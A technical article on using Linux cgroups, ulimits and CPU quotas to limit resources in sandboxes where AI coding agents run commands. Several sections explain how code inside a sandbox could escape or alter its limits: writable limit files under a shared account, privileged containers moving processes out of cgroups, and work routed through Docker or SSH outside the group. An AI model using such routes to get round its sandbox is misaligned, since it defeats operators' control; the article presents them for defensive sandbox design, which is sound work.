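# Linux cgroups, ulimits and process limits in sandboxes where AI agents run code

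## How an agent's command becomes processes that Linux can limit

Resource limits in Linux cap how much processor time, memory and other machine capacity a running program may use. They are settings in the kernel, the core program of the operating system, which controls the hardware and starts and stops all other programs. Administrators have long used these limits to keep one user or service from slowing down everyone else on a machine. The limits now also matter for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model works on a task by running commands on a computer and reading the results. An agent fixing a software bug will typically run the project's tests, compile code and install packages, and the memory and time each command will need are hard to predict.

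The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which requests one action, usually a shell command. A program called the agent harness, such as Claude Code, OpenHands or SWE-agent, passes the command to the operating system and returns the output to the model. The command normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates it from the rest of the machine.

### From one line of text to six processes

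Suppose the model has edited a Python project and requests the command `pytest -n 4`. Pytest runs a project's tests, and `-n 4`, an option from a common add-on, spreads them over four workers. Coding agents routinely run tests. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents on 144 software tasks and found that running tests took 73% of all shell-command time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash.

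The harness extracts the command from the model's output and starts a shell to run it. The shell is a process, which is a running program with its own memory, open files and process ID, the number the kernel uses to identify it. Linux creates a process in two steps. In a fork, the kernel makes a near-copy of the process that requested it. In an exec, the copy replaces its program with another and keeps its process ID. So the harness forks, and the copy execs the shell. The shell reads the command and starts pytest the same way, though some shells skip the fork when only one command is left to run. Pytest then starts four workers, each a separate Python process. Counting the shell, that makes six processes, or five if the shell skipped the fork, and the tests may well start others, such as a compiler or a database.

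Each process contains one or more threads, which are streams of instructions that the kernel can run on several processor cores at once. Each process has its own memory, which its threads share. A process also has a user ID, the number of the account it runs under. The kernel checks this ID before it lets the process open a file or interfere with another process. User ID 0 is root, the administrator, and commands inside containers often run as root.

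When a process ends, it leaves its parent an exit code, a number from 0 to 255. Zero means success, and pytest exits with 1 if any test failed. A process can also end because of a signal, which is a numbered notice from the kernel. A program can catch signal 15 (SIGTERM) and clean up before it ends, but it can't catch signal 9 (SIGKILL). When a signal kills a process, shells report an exit code of 128 plus the signal's number, so 137 points to SIGKILL. The model often receives little more than this code and whatever the command printed before it stopped.

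The sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of ordinary processes that run on the host's kernel with a private view of files, processes and the network, and usually with limits on the resources the group can use. A virtual machine runs a second kernel on simulated hardware, so the memory the operator assigns to it is already a limit, and that kernel can set further limits on the processes it runs.

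Where the harness runs determines whether it shares limits with its commands. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code in the same container as its commands, so a memory limit on the container would cover both. Other harnesses run outside the container and send each command to the container software, which starts a shell inside. That shell takes its limits from the container, so limits set on the harness don't affect it.

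### Limits on one process and limits on a group

Linux limits processes through ulimits and cgroups. A ulimit, or rlimit, is a limit that the kernel attaches to each process separately, and the shell command that sets it is also called `ulimit`. A cgroup, short for control group, is a named set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel counts and limits. Within the cgroup system, a separate controller handles each resource, such as memory or processor time.

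When a process forks, the child gets a copy of its parent's ulimits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document, specifies that the child also starts in its parent's cgroup. By default, all threads of a process stay in the same cgroup. Cgroups can contain other cgroups, and a limit on the outer one applies to everything inside it. If the harness sets the limits before the shell starts, the pytest workers start under them, so the harness doesn't need to find and limit each worker.

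A child process inherits its parent's ulimits and cgroup, but its usage is counted separately against each ulimit and together with that of the other processes in the group against the cgroup's limits.

The families also differ in what they count as memory. When a program requests memory, the kernel at first only reserves a range of addresses. It assigns physical memory (RAM) later, piece by piece, as the program writes to those addresses. Reserved memory is the whole range, and resident memory is the part that occupies RAM. Some programs reserve many gigabytes but use little of that memory. The ulimit commonly used for memory caps reserved memory, while the cgroup memory controller counts RAM in use.

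The table compares a ulimit of 1 GiB (1,024 MiB) on each of ten processes with a cgroup limit of 1 GiB on all ten together. In the first three rows, for simplicity, each process reserves only the memory it uses.

| What the ten processes do | Total RAM in use or wanted | Ulimit of 1 GiB on each | Cgroup limit of 1 GiB on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses 90 MiB | 900 MiB | No effect | No effect |
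| Each uses 900 MiB | About 8.8 GiB | No effect | The group hits the limit |
| One needs 1.5 GiB, nine use almost nothing | About 1.5 GiB | The large process hits the limit | The group hits the limit |
| One reserves 4 GiB but uses 50 MiB, nine use almost nothing | About 50 MiB | The kernel refuses the reservation | No effect |

The second row matters most for agents. On a machine with 8 GiB of RAM, ten processes can use up all the memory while each stays within its 1 GiB ulimit, and an eleventh would be allowed another 1 GiB. In normal use, a test runner may start several workers, each with its own limit. The last row shows the opposite fault, where the ulimit blocks a harmless program. Ulimits are still useful for stopping a single runaway process early, and some cover things that no cgroup controller does, such as the size of a single file. But an operator needs a cgroup or a virtual machine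 to limit the total resources a tool call can use.

In *Adding Generic Process Containers to the Linux Kernel*, Menage gave much the same reason for building cgroups, arguing that Linux had plenty of controls for individual processes but much weaker support for applying them to groups of related processes.

### Why a command uses too much

A command that uses gigabytes of memory is often working correctly, because some projects need that much. Zheng and colleagues measured an average peak of 4 GB for shell commands on a task in pydicom, a medical imaging library, and 291 MB on a task in a network streaming tool. A limit that suits the streaming tool would make the pydicom task impossible, and the agent might then waste effort looking for a bug that does not exist.

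Bugs are another cause. Generated code may contain a loop that never ends, a list that grows without bound, or a function that starts a new process each time it runs. An agent can make a small leak worse by repeating the same command. Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with Haiku and in 108 of 111 with GLM. Memory accumulated over these repeats, by up to 502 MB. The harness can also have bugs. If it stops a slow command by killing only the shell, pytest and its workers may keep running in the background and compete with the next tool call for memory.

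Hostile code can also arrive through a dependency, a package the project needs to run, even if neither the model nor the user intends any harm. Package managers for Python and JavaScript can run a package's own scripts during installation, with the same permissions as the agent's other commands. An attacker who has tampered with a package can use those scripts to mine cryptocurrency on the operator's machine or to set off a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can run nothing else.

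The kernel's counters do not distinguish between these cases. The memory controller counts four gigabytes of test data and four gigabytes of leaked memory the same way, but each case needs a different response. Heavy but legitimate work should get a higher limit or run more slowly. A buggy program should be stopped quickly, with an error message that lets the model work out what happened. With hostile code, the operator has to assume that the author knows about the limits and will try to get around them or stay just below them. A cryptocurrency miner that keeps within its share of the processor, for example, can run for as long as the sandbox exists.

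### What the limits protect

Resource limits keep a machine available to everyone else who needs it, which Ubuntu's *cgroups* presents as their main security benefit. If a cgroup constrains a program that leaks memory, or a service that an attacker has taken over, the kernel slows or ends that program before it can bring down the whole system.

Resource limits do very little for secrecy or for the safety of files. A script needs only a few kilobytes of memory and a few milliseconds to read a password file and send it to a server abroad, and a command that deletes a home directory needs about as little. Any limit that still lets pytest start would allow both. In addition to resource limits, an operator therefore needs file permissions, a container without the secrets in it, and rules about which network addresses a process may reach.

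### A short history, and the end of version 1

Ulimits come from Unix, on which Linux is modelled. The system call behind them appeared in 1983 in 4.2BSD, a version of Unix from Berkeley. Menage and other engineers at Google later developed cgroups under the name "process containers". *KS2007* (Corbet, 2007) reported that September that the patch had just been renamed "control groups". Kernel developers merged it later that year for Linux 2.6.24, released in January 2008. Various people then added controllers with little coordination, and the result was inconsistent and hard to manage, according to the manual page in CS50's *cgroups*. Version 1 even allowed the threads of one process to sit in different cgroups, which made no sense for memory, since threads share it. A redesigned version 2 began to enter the kernel in 2014, as Corbet (2024) recounts in *The twilight of the version-1 memory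 controller*. Heo's reference document is dated October 2015, and version 2 became official with Linux 4.5 in March 2016.

Ten years on, version 1 has almost disappeared from new systems, though some software still supports it. Systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions, has dropped it in two steps. Systemd 256, released in June 2024, refuses by default to boot under version 1, and systemd 258, released in September 2025, removed support altogether, as LWN's *Systemd v258 released* (2025) reported. Distributions get these changes with the systemd version they ship. Kubernetes' *KEP-5573* (2025) lists Fedora 43 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 as version 2 only, while users of Debian 13, which has systemd 257, can still re-enable version 1 with a boot option.

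Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines and hosts many sandboxes, has deprecated version 1 and turned it off by default, but has not yet deleted it. It put version 1 into maintenance mode in release 1.31. Since release 1.35, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, will not start on a version 1 system unless an administrator sets `failCgroupV1` to false. That override remains in release 1.38 and will be removed in some later release, according to Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026). On 6 December 2026, Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026) still listed 1.38 as scheduled for 16 December.

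The kernel keeps parts of cgroups version 1 behind build options that have been off by default since Linux 6.12. Johansen (2025), in *enable MEMCG_V1 and CPUSETS_V1 on Noble 6.14+*, proposed turning them back on in Ubuntu's kernel for Google Cloud because many workloads still needed them. runc, which many container systems use to start containers, will have at least one maintained branch with version 1 support until May 2029, according to its list of *Deprecated features*.

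Someone setting up a sandbox today can safely assume it uses cgroup version 2, and can confirm this by checking that `stat -fc %T /sys/fs/cgroup/` prints `cgroup2fs`. Old software inside the sandbox can still cause trouble. Kubernetes' *About cgroup v2* warns that Node.js, which runs JavaScript, reliably detects version 2 memory limits only from release 20.3.0. Earlier releases may base their memory use on the host's total memory, try to use far more than the container allows, and hit the limit. An agent repairing an old project is quite likely to encounter one of these releases.

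## Control groups: which processes a limit covers

The Linux kernel arranges cgroups in a tree, which appears as directories, normally under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Each directory is one cgroup, and its files hold the group's member list, usage figures and limits. These files aren't stored on disk. Reading one returns the kernel's current figures, and writing to one changes a setting. An administrator can create a group with `mkdir`, limit it with `echo`, and remove it with `rmdir` once it has no child groups or live processes.

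### One tree for every process

When the machine starts, the tree has only the root cgroup, which contains all processes. Groups can then be added below the root, but each process still belongs to exactly one group. Heo presents this rule as a lesson from version 1, which allowed many trees, so a process could be in one group for memory and another for processor time. In practice, most administrators gave each controller its own tree and had to repeat the same steps in each.

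The `cgroup.procs` file in each group's directory lists the IDs of the processes in that group, and `/proc/5140/cgroup` gives the path of the group that process 5140 is in. A new process starts in its parent's group, and a program can move it later by writing its ID to another group's `cgroup.procs` file. All the process's threads move with it, but child processes it has already started stay where they are.

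### Switching on the controllers

A new cgroup directory sets no limits by itself. The file for a hard memory limit, `memory.max`, appears in it only after the memory controller is enabled in the parent group's `cgroup.subtree_control` file, which starts out empty. Writing `+memory` to that file creates the memory files in every child group.

A group can pass on only the controllers that its parent has passed to it, so an administrator has to enable them level by level, starting at the root. Skipping a level produces the error ENOENT, according to Debian's *cgroups(7)* manual page. The shell prints this as "No such file or directory", which is confusing because the file being written to exists.

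The administrator can also enable a controller for only the upper levels of the hierarchy. Suppose the cpu and memory controllers are enabled for each sandbox, but only the memory controller is enabled for the groups inside it. The kernel then divides processor time between sandboxes, but all threads within a sandbox compete directly, regardless of their group. If a test run keeps 19 threads busy and the harness has one, the harness gets about a twentieth of the sandbox's processor time.

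### Two sandboxes built by hand

The commands below build a small tree for two agents. They are meant for a test machine where no other program manages cgroups, and they need root privileges.

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+memory +pids" > cgroup.subtree_control
for s in sandbox-a sandbox-b; do
  mkdir $s
  echo "+memory +pids" > $s/cgroup.subtree_control
  mkdir $s/harness $s/commands
  echo 4G  > $s/memory.max
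  echo 3G  > $s/commands/memory.max
  echo 200 > $s/commands/pids.max
done
```

The pids controller caps the number of processes and threads. If the host has 6 GiB of RAM, the result looks like this:

```
/sys/fs/cgroup        the host, 6 GiB of RAM
├── sandbox-a         4 GiB
│   ├── harness       no limit of its own
│   └── commands      3 GiB, 200 processes and threads
└── sandbox-b         4 GiB
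    ├── harness       no limit of its own
    └── commands      3 GiB, 200 processes and threads
```

The harness has its own group because it can't run directly in `sandbox-a`. Once a group passes the memory controller to its children, the kernel allows processes only in the leaves, the groups with no children. The root is exempt. A group can have both processes and child groups until it switches on a controller for its children, as Debian explains. An administrator who tries to switch on memory control while processes are still in the group gets the error "Device or resource busy" and has to move them into a child group first. A special thread mode relaxes the rule for a few controllers, including cpu and pids, but not for memory.

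The rule exists because version 1 let processes in a parent group compete with whole child groups, and controllers handled this differently. The cpu controller treated each thread in the parent as equal to a child group, so the children's shares changed whenever the parent started another thread. For memory, Heo writes, there was no way to control the competition. When every process is in a leaf group, the kernel only has to divide resources between groups.

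### Which limits apply to a test worker

Suppose the harness is process 5120, and root has moved it into the `harness` cgroup with `echo 5120 > sandbox-a/harness/cgroup.procs`. If the harness then starts a shell in the usual way, the shell and its test workers also start in `harness`, where the 3 GiB limit doesn't apply. Moving the shell afterwards is risky because any workers it has already started would stay in `harness`.

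The harness can avoid this by acting between the fork and the exec. It forks, and the copy writes `0` (meaning "this process") to `sandbox-a/commands/cgroup.procs` before it execs the shell. Newer kernels can also create a process directly in another group, with an option of the `clone3` system call. The patch that proposed it, *clone3: allow spawning processes into cgroups*, lists as one benefit that the new process's initial resource use is no longer counted toward the wrong group. The option also avoids a global lock that makes moving processes slow.

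Some harnesses create a new control group for each tool call, but container software can prevent this. *TideSand* (2026) describes a system for sharing machines among agent sandboxes. For this reason, the system had to apply per-call limits to the whole sandbox's group.

A pytest worker started from this shell is in `/sandbox-a/commands`. When it needs more memory, the kernel adds the amount to the counts for both `commands` and `sandbox-a` and checks both limits. If the harness is using 0.5 GiB, the commands reach their own limit first, at 3 GiB. If the harness is using 1.5 GiB, the commands can use only 2.5 GiB before the sandbox reaches its 4 GiB limit.

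The kernel frees memory, and if necessary kills a process, only inside the group that has reached its limit. If `commands` reaches its 3 GiB limit, the kernel won't kill the harness, but if `sandbox-a` reaches its 4 GiB limit, it may. An operator should therefore leave enough room between the two limits for all the memory the harness needs.

Writing `10G` to `commands/memory.max` would succeed but have little effect, because the 4 GiB limit above it would still apply. A group can only tighten the limits it inherits.

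The limits on `sandbox-b` never apply to this worker, but the other agent can still affect it. The two sandboxes may use 8 GiB between them, but the host has only 6 GiB. The kernel permits this over-commitment, which is often sensible because agents rarely reach their peak memory use at the same time. If they do, the host runs out of memory while both sandboxes are within their limits.

### Handing over part of the tree

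In this example, root created all the groups. Often the harness should be able to create and limit groups itself, but not change the resources the sandbox as a whole receives. Kernel developers call this delegation.

The older method uses file ownership. Root makes the harness's user account the owner of the `sandbox-a` directory and of two files in it, `cgroup.procs` and `cgroup.subtree_control`. Root keeps ownership of `memory.max`, `pids.max` and the other limit files in that directory, because they determine how much of the parent's resources `sandbox-a` can use. The harness can then create the `commands` directory inside `sandbox-a`. It owns the new directory and the files in it, so it can set the 3 GiB limit there.

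An ordinary user can move a process only with write access to `cgroup.procs` in both the destination group and the nearest group that contains the old and new locations. An account that owns both sandboxes still can't move a process from `sandbox-b` to `sandbox-a`, because their nearest common group is the root group, which the account can't write to. For the same reason, the root user has to put the first process into each sandbox.

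File ownership isn't enough to protect limits when a user delegates part of the tree to a process running under the same account. In Debian's example, a user who has received part of the tree runs a container in it. The container's processes run under the user's account, so they have the same rights as the user to the container's limit files. The newer method solves this with a cgroup namespace, a private view of the tree in which the container's group appears as the root. If the administrator has mounted the cgroup filesystem with the `nsdelegate` option, the kernel stops processes inside the namespace from changing the limits at its top or moving a process across its boundary.

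A harness and its commands often share an account too. If the harness can write to `commands/memory.max`, so can any script the agent runs, unless the commands run under another account, in a narrower namespace or without write access to the cgroup files. Without one of these restrictions, the 3 GiB limit protects against accidents but not hostile code. The operator can still rely on the 4 GiB limit, which neither the harness nor its commands can change.

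On most Linux hosts, systemd manages the tree from the root down. Its developers ask that only one program manage each group, although the kernel doesn't enforce this, and in their guide to delegation they warn other programs never to create groups directly under the root. A harness or container manager should instead run as a systemd service with `Delegate=yes`. systemd then leaves everything below that service's group alone but still controls the limits on the group itself. It makes the controllers available without switching them on, so the program has to move itself into a child group and then write to `cgroup.subtree_control` to enable them. The developers recommend one child group for the supervising program and a sibling group for each container, the same layout as `harness` and `commands`.

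### Agent code that runs as root

Root on the host can write to any limit file, regardless of who owns it. Root inside a container can usually read its limits but not change them, because Kubernetes mounts `/sys/fs/cgroup` read-only in containers by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configure writable cgroups for containers*.

Privileged mode removes this protection. Operators turn it on mostly to run Docker inside a container, which some coding benchmarks need. In a guide updated in June 2026, the cloud provider CoreWeave mentions SWE-bench as a use and warns that users of privileged containers can change their resource limits and move processes out of their assigned cgroups. An operator who runs an agent this way should not rely on the container's cgroup limits, and should set a firm limit somewhere the agent's root account can't access. A virtual machine works well for this because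 root inside it can't change how much memory the host has given the machine, even though it can change every limit in its own kernel's cgroup tree.

Some programs have a good reason to create groups inside their container. Ray, a framework for running AI workloads on many machines, puts its own system processes and users' code in the same container. Google Cloud offers write access to cgroups without privileged mode so that Ray can reserve resources for the system processes. Kubernetes' *KEP-5474* (2025) proposes a general setting for such access, planned as an early, experimental feature for release 1.38. The setting requires `nsdelegate`, so a container could divide its share of resources but not enlarge it.

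Even so, a container can use up nearly all of the host's memory by creating cgroups, because each one takes up kernel resources that don't all count towards the container's memory limit. In a test by the proposal's developers, a container with a limit of 128 MiB created about 42,000 groups. Its recorded memory rose only from 97 MB to 122 MB, but the host's available memory fell from 14.3 GB to about 20 MB, and Kubernetes marked the machine as not ready for work. Kubernetes will therefore cap each pod, its unit of one or more containers, at 250 groups nested at most 50 deep. Operators who delegate part of a tree by hand can set the same caps with `cgroup.max.descendants` and `cgroup.max.depth`. The caps count only live groups, but a deleted group can still occupy kernel memory until the kernel finishes cleaning it up.

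### Memory that stays behind

The kernel charges memory to the group that first used it, and the charge stays there until the memory is freed. If a process moves to another group, the kernel charges its new memory to that group but leaves the charges for its existing memory where they were.

Suppose the harness starts a database in its own group, the database takes up 800 MiB, and the operator then moves it to `commands`. The 800 MiB still count toward the harness's group, so the processes in `commands` could occupy about 3.8 GiB of RAM when that group's count is at its 3 GiB limit. The move doesn't affect the limit on `sandbox-a`, because its count includes both groups. If a process moved from one sandbox to another, however, the memory it was already using would still count toward the old sandbox's limit.

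Heo writes that charges are deliberately not transferred when a process moves to another group, because transferring them would slow down common operations, and advises against moving processes often. It is better to put a process in the right group when it starts and change the group's limits later if necessary.

Shared files cause a similar problem for anyone measuring how much memory agents use. If two sandboxes read the same library from a shared disk image, the kernel may keep one copy in RAM and charge it to the sandbox that read the library first. The same test suite can then appear to need less memory in the second sandbox.

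### Work that outside services do

A cgroup covers a process and its descendants, but not work they request from programs outside the group. For example, `docker run` sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service, which has the container started. The container's processes are not descendants of the shell that ran the command, so they don't start in its cgroup. According to Tenable's *5.25 Ensure that cgroup usage is confirmed*, they go into a group called `docker` unless an administrator chooses another. On hosts where systemd manages Docker's groups, the default is `system.slice`. The daemon's own work, such as downloading and unpacking an image, counts towards the daemon's group.

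The same thing happens with any service that runs jobs on request, such as a task scheduler. This matters even when the agent isn't hostile. If a project's tests start a database through Docker, the database's memory doesn't count toward the sandbox's limit.

University computing clusters had this problem long before coding agents did. Many of them use Slurm, a scheduler that starts each user's job in a cgroup with the memory and processors the user asked for. UCSC Genomics Institute's *Using Docker under Slurm* says that Slurm can't limit a container started through Docker and asks users to set limits on the container itself, which relies on every user remembering to do so. Arvados, a system for running scientific workflows, has an option that puts the container under the job's own cgroup, so the job's limits apply automatically.

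Logging in over SSH creates the same gap, because the SSH service starts the user's session. A Slurm module closes it by moving each new session into the user's running job. Slurm can then count the session's processes as part of the job and clean them up when the job ends, according to SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*.

The simplest way to keep an agent's processes under the sandbox's limit is to give the agent no access to host services that can start processes. If its work needs containers, the operator can run a separate container daemon inside the sandbox's part of the cgroup tree, preferably in a virtual machine, so that the sandbox's limit covers everything the daemon starts.

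Even a correct configuration needs checking, because the container software can have bugs. Chainguard's *CVE-2025-47291* describes a bug in containerd versions 2.0.1 through 2.0.4 that put some containers outside the part of the tree that Kubernetes manages, so some of its limits had no effect on them. The bug affected containers with user namespaces, which operators turn on to make containers safer. An operator can check for this kind of bug by starting a test command through the agent and reading `/proc/<PID>/cgroup` for that process on the host. If the path doesn't run through the sandbox's group, the sandbox's limits don't apply.

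## CPU weights and quotas

Each processor core runs one thread at a time. When more threads are ready than there are cores, the kernel's scheduler switches between them, usually running each for a few milliseconds at a time. "Core" here means a logical CPU, the unit Linux counts, so a chip with four physical cores that can each run two threads at once counts as eight cores.

The cpu controller changes how much CPU time each cgroup gets. A weight sets a group's share when groups compete, while a quota caps its CPU time even if other cores are idle. A separate controller, cpuset, restricts a group to particular cores. These settings can make a process's threads run less often, but they don't kill the process.

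### Sharing by weight

A group's `cpu.weight` file holds a number from 1 to 10,000, with 100 as the default. When sibling groups want more CPU time than the machine has, each gets this share:

```
share = group's weight / sum of the weights of all siblings that want CPU time
```

Suppose the host in the earlier example has 16 cores. These commands switch on the cpu controller for both sandboxes and for the groups inside `sandbox-a`, then raise the weight of `sandbox-b`:

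```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
echo "+cpu" > cgroup.subtree_control
echo "+cpu" > sandbox-a/cgroup.subtree_control
echo 300 > sandbox-b/cpu.weight
```

If both sandboxes run enough threads to fill the machine, `sandbox-a` gets 100/400 of the CPU time, or 4 of the 16 cores, and `sandbox-b` gets 300/400, or 12 cores. If `sandbox-b` goes idle, its weight no longer counts and `sandbox-a` can use all 16 cores. If `sandbox-b` runs one single-threaded command, `sandbox-a` can use the other 15. A third busy group with a weight of 100, such as the host's system services, would raise the total weight to 500 and cut `sandbox-a` to 3.2 cores.

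With weights, no core sits idle while a thread is waiting for one, but a command's speed depends on how busy the other sandboxes are. A test run with 16 busy threads in `sandbox-a` takes about four times as long when `sandbox-b` is busy, so a timeout that works on a quiet host may be too short.

Weights also work inside a sandbox if the cpu controller is switched on there. `harness` and `commands` each have a weight of 100, so the harness can get half of the sandbox's CPU time when it needs it, however many test threads are busy. For work that can wait, an operator can write `1` to a group's `cpu.idle` file, which gives the group very low priority relative to its siblings.

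### CPU shares, the older unit

Docker still accepts CPU priorities as CPU shares, the cgroup version 1 unit. Kubernetes still calculates shares from a container's CPU request, which it also uses to choose a machine with enough CPU available. A request for one core becomes 1,024 shares. Shares range from 2 to 262,144, and the default is 1,024.

On a version 2 system, the low-level program that starts the container converts shares to a weight. The original formula mapped one range onto the other in a straight line:

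```
weight = 1 + (shares − 2) × 9999 / 262142
```

This turned the old default of 1,024 into 39, well below the new default of 100. As Kubernetes' *New Conversion from cgroup v1 CPU Shares to v2 CPU Weight* (2026) explains, containers therefore lost priority to other programs on the host when a machine moved to version 2. The replacement is a curve that passes through the minimum, default and maximum of both ranges:

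```
weight = 10^(L²/612 + 125L/612 − 7/34), rounded up, where L = log2(shares)
```

For 1,024 shares, L is 10 and the exponent is exactly 2, so the weight is 100. The announcement gives 102, which appears to be a mistake.

| CPU request | Shares | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 core | 102 | 4 | 17 |
| 1 core | 1,024 | 39 | 100 |
| 4 cores | 4,096 | 157 | 303 |

The new weights are not proportional to the requests. A container that requests four cores gets only about three times the weight of one that requests a single core, so small containers now get more CPU relative to large ones than they did before. If one four-core container and four one-core containers are siblings on an 8-core machine and all are busy, the large one gets 303/703 of the CPU, or about 3.4 cores, which is less than it requested.

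The new formula was introduced in runc 1.3.2 and crun 1.23, the two programs that commonly do the conversion, not in Kubernetes itself. Two machines running the same Kubernetes release can therefore give the same container different weights. An operator can tell which formula applied by reading the container's `cpu.weight`.

### A quota for each period

The `cpu.max` file holds two numbers in microseconds: the CPU time a group may use, and the period in which it may use it. The default, `max 100000`, means no limit and a period of 100 ms. This command limits the agent's commands to 200 ms of CPU time in every 100 ms, which equals two cores:

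```
echo "200000 100000" > sandbox-a/commands/cpu.max
```

The quota can exceed the period because CPU time adds up across cores. Suppose the agent starts a test run with 16 busy threads, one on each core. Together they use 16 ms of CPU time every millisecond, so they exhaust the 200 ms quota after 12.5 ms. The kernel then throttles them for the remaining 87.5 ms of the period. Each new period renews the quota, so this cycle repeats ten times a second.

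The 12.5 ms is an average, because the kernel hands quota to each core in slices, which are 5 ms by default according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*. The 200 ms quota makes 40 slices for 16 cores, so eight threads get three slices and run for about 15 ms, while the other eight get two and run for about 10 ms. A core can also carry over up to about 1 ms of unused quota, so a group may briefly exceed its limit, though its average use stays within the limit.

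The extra threads don't make a long job faster. If the tests need 60 seconds of CPU time, they take about 30 seconds with either 16 threads or two. Two threads would use exactly two cores and rarely be throttled. *Container-aware GOMAXPROCS* (Pratt and Amedee, 2025) describes a quota as a limit on throughput and the number of threads as a limit on parallelism. It calls throttling a blunt mechanism because it pauses the whole program until the period ends. Even a program that normally uses few cores can be throttled, for example when the language runtime briefly uses many threads to free unused memory.

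An operator should set the quota on `commands` and leave the harness outside it. If the quota were on `sandbox-a`, busy tests could use it up and the kernel would stop the harness too, for most of each period. A higher weight for the harness wouldn't prevent this, because child groups can't get more CPU time once their parent's quota runs out.

Agents' commands often come in bursts, with idle time while the model writes its next request. The `cpu.max.burst` file lets a group save some unused quota for later. With a burst setting of 200,000, a group that has been idle could use 400 ms of CPU time in one period, so the 16 threads would run for 25 ms before their first pause. That helps a command that lasts a fraction of a second but makes almost no difference to a test suite that runs for minutes. The default is zero because other groups on the host may have to wait during a burst.

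A longer period also allows longer bursts, at the price of longer pauses. The kernel accepts periods from 1 ms to 1 second.

Unlike a weight, a quota applies even when the host is otherwise idle. The 16 threads still wait 87.5 ms out of every 100 ms, even with all 16 cores free. Operators accept this waste mainly to get predictable speeds, but a quota is only an upper limit. Twenty sandboxes with two-core quotas on a 16-core host can't all have two cores at once. To get repeatable timings, operators also have to keep the total of the quotas below the number of cores, leaving some room for the host's own programs.

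### Reading the throttling counters

The `cpu.stat` file records whether a quota has slowed a group down. The counters only ever increase, so the harness has to read them before and after a command and subtract. For the 30-second test run above, the increases would ideally be:

```
usage_usec       60000000
nr_periods            300
nr_throttled          300
throttled_usec  420000000
```

The group used 60 seconds of CPU time, and the kernel throttled it in all 300 periods. The last figure adds up the waiting on every core (16 cores × 87.5 ms × 300 periods), so a 30-second command can record 420 seconds of throttling. The ratio of `nr_throttled` to `nr_periods` is easier to interpret. A ratio near 1 means the quota is holding the command back almost all the time, while a slow command with a ratio near 0 is slow for some other reason.

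The throttling counters in `cpu.stat` cover only the group's own quota. If the limit is on `sandbox-a`, `commands/cpu.stat` shows no throttling even while the tests are stalled. The operator has to read `cpu.stat` in `sandbox-a`, or `cpu.stat.local` in `commands`, where the waiting time includes waits caused by limits set higher in the hierarchy.

The throttling counters also don't show when a command is slow because of its group's weight. The `cpu.pressure` file helps here because it records the share of time that threads were ready to run but had to wait for a core.

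### Restricting a group to certain cores

The cpuset controller restricts a group to a list of cores. Once an administrator has enabled it in the same way as the cpu controller, this command confines the agent's commands to the first two:

```
echo 0-1 > sandbox-a/commands/cpuset.cpus
```

The 16 test threads now take turns on two cores and get an eighth of a core each on average. Their total CPU time is the same as under the two-core quota, but the threads never all stop together.

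However, a cpuset is rigid. It can't grant half a core, and other groups may use the same two cores unless the administrator reserves them. If another sandbox is busy on cores 0 and 1, the tests slow down even while the other 14 cores are idle. Reserving the cores prevents this but leaves them idle whenever the agent is waiting for the model. The kernel may also grant fewer cores than listed if the parent group doesn't have them, and `cpuset.cpus.effective` shows which cores were actually granted.

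Cpusets have one clear advantage over quotas for coding agents, because when a program asks the kernel which cores it may run on, the answer reflects its cpuset but not its quota.

### Programs that start a worker for every core

Build and test tools often start one worker per core. Developers commonly compile with `make -j$(nproc)`, where `nproc` prints the number of available cores, and run Python tests with `pytest -n auto`. This works well on their own computers, but in a container with a quota, the tool may count all the cores of a large host.

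CircleCI is a commercial service that runs projects' tests. Its article *Docker Executor returning Total Host CPU Cores* explains that `nproc` and `lscpu` in its containers report the host's cores, not the share the customer has chosen. According to pytest-xdist's *Running tests across multiple CPUs*, `-n auto` starts one worker for each physical core.

Suppose the host has 32 physical cores and the sandbox has a two-core quota. Pytest starts 32 workers, and each gets a sixteenth of a core on average. A test that needs one second of CPU time takes about 16 seconds. If the test has a five-second timeout, it fails even though the code is correct.

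The extra workers also multiply memory use, because each loads its own copy of the project. At 300 MiB each, two workers need 600 MiB, but 32 need about 9.4 GiB, roughly three times the 3 GiB limit on `commands`, so the wrong core count makes the tests run out of memory. CircleCI lists CPU contention and out-of-memory kills among the results of tools detecting cores automatically.

Numerical libraries can make this worse by starting one thread per core in every worker. With 64 threads in each of 32 workers, the test run would have 2,048 threads, more than ten times the example's limit of 200 processes and threads.

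Lowering the CPU quota doesn't help, because the tool starts just as many workers and they use about as much memory for longer. The operator has to reduce the number of workers or use a version of the tool that reads the quota.

### Which programs read the quota

Several widely used programs have only recently begun to read quotas. Brady (2025) announced in *coreutils-9.8 released [stable]* that `nproc` now takes version 2 quotas into account. Containers often have packages older than that September 2025 release, so `make -j$(nproc)` can start two jobs in one image and 64 in another on the same host. `make -j` without a number sets no limit on jobs, regardless of the `nproc` version.

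Pratt and Amedee explain that since version 1.25, released in August 2025, a Go program limits its parallel threads to the CPU quota and checks periodically whether the quota has changed. This requires the project's `go.mod` file to name Go 1.25.0 or later, so an agent working on an older project may still get the old behaviour from a new compiler. Go's source code also rounds fractional limits up to whole cores and raises any limit below two cores to two.

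In the commit that added the feature, Go's *runtime* reads only the limit on the process's own group, while `nproc` also checks the groups above it. If the operator set a quota on `sandbox-a` but not on `commands`, `nproc` would find it and a Go program would not. This is another reason to set the quota directly on `commands`.

Java has read quotas for much longer, but it also used to estimate a core count from CPU shares. OpenJDK's *Do not use CPU Shares to compute active processor count* describes the results on a 32-core machine. Java counted one processor with 512 shares and two with 2,048, but all 32 with 1,024, because that is the default value and Java treated it as no setting. The estimate was unreliable because a group's share of CPU time also depends on which other groups are busy, which changes all the time. Java 19 dropped the estimate, as did updates to older releases, including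 17.0.4 and 11.0.17, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*. In a container with a weight but no quota, Java now counts every core available to it.

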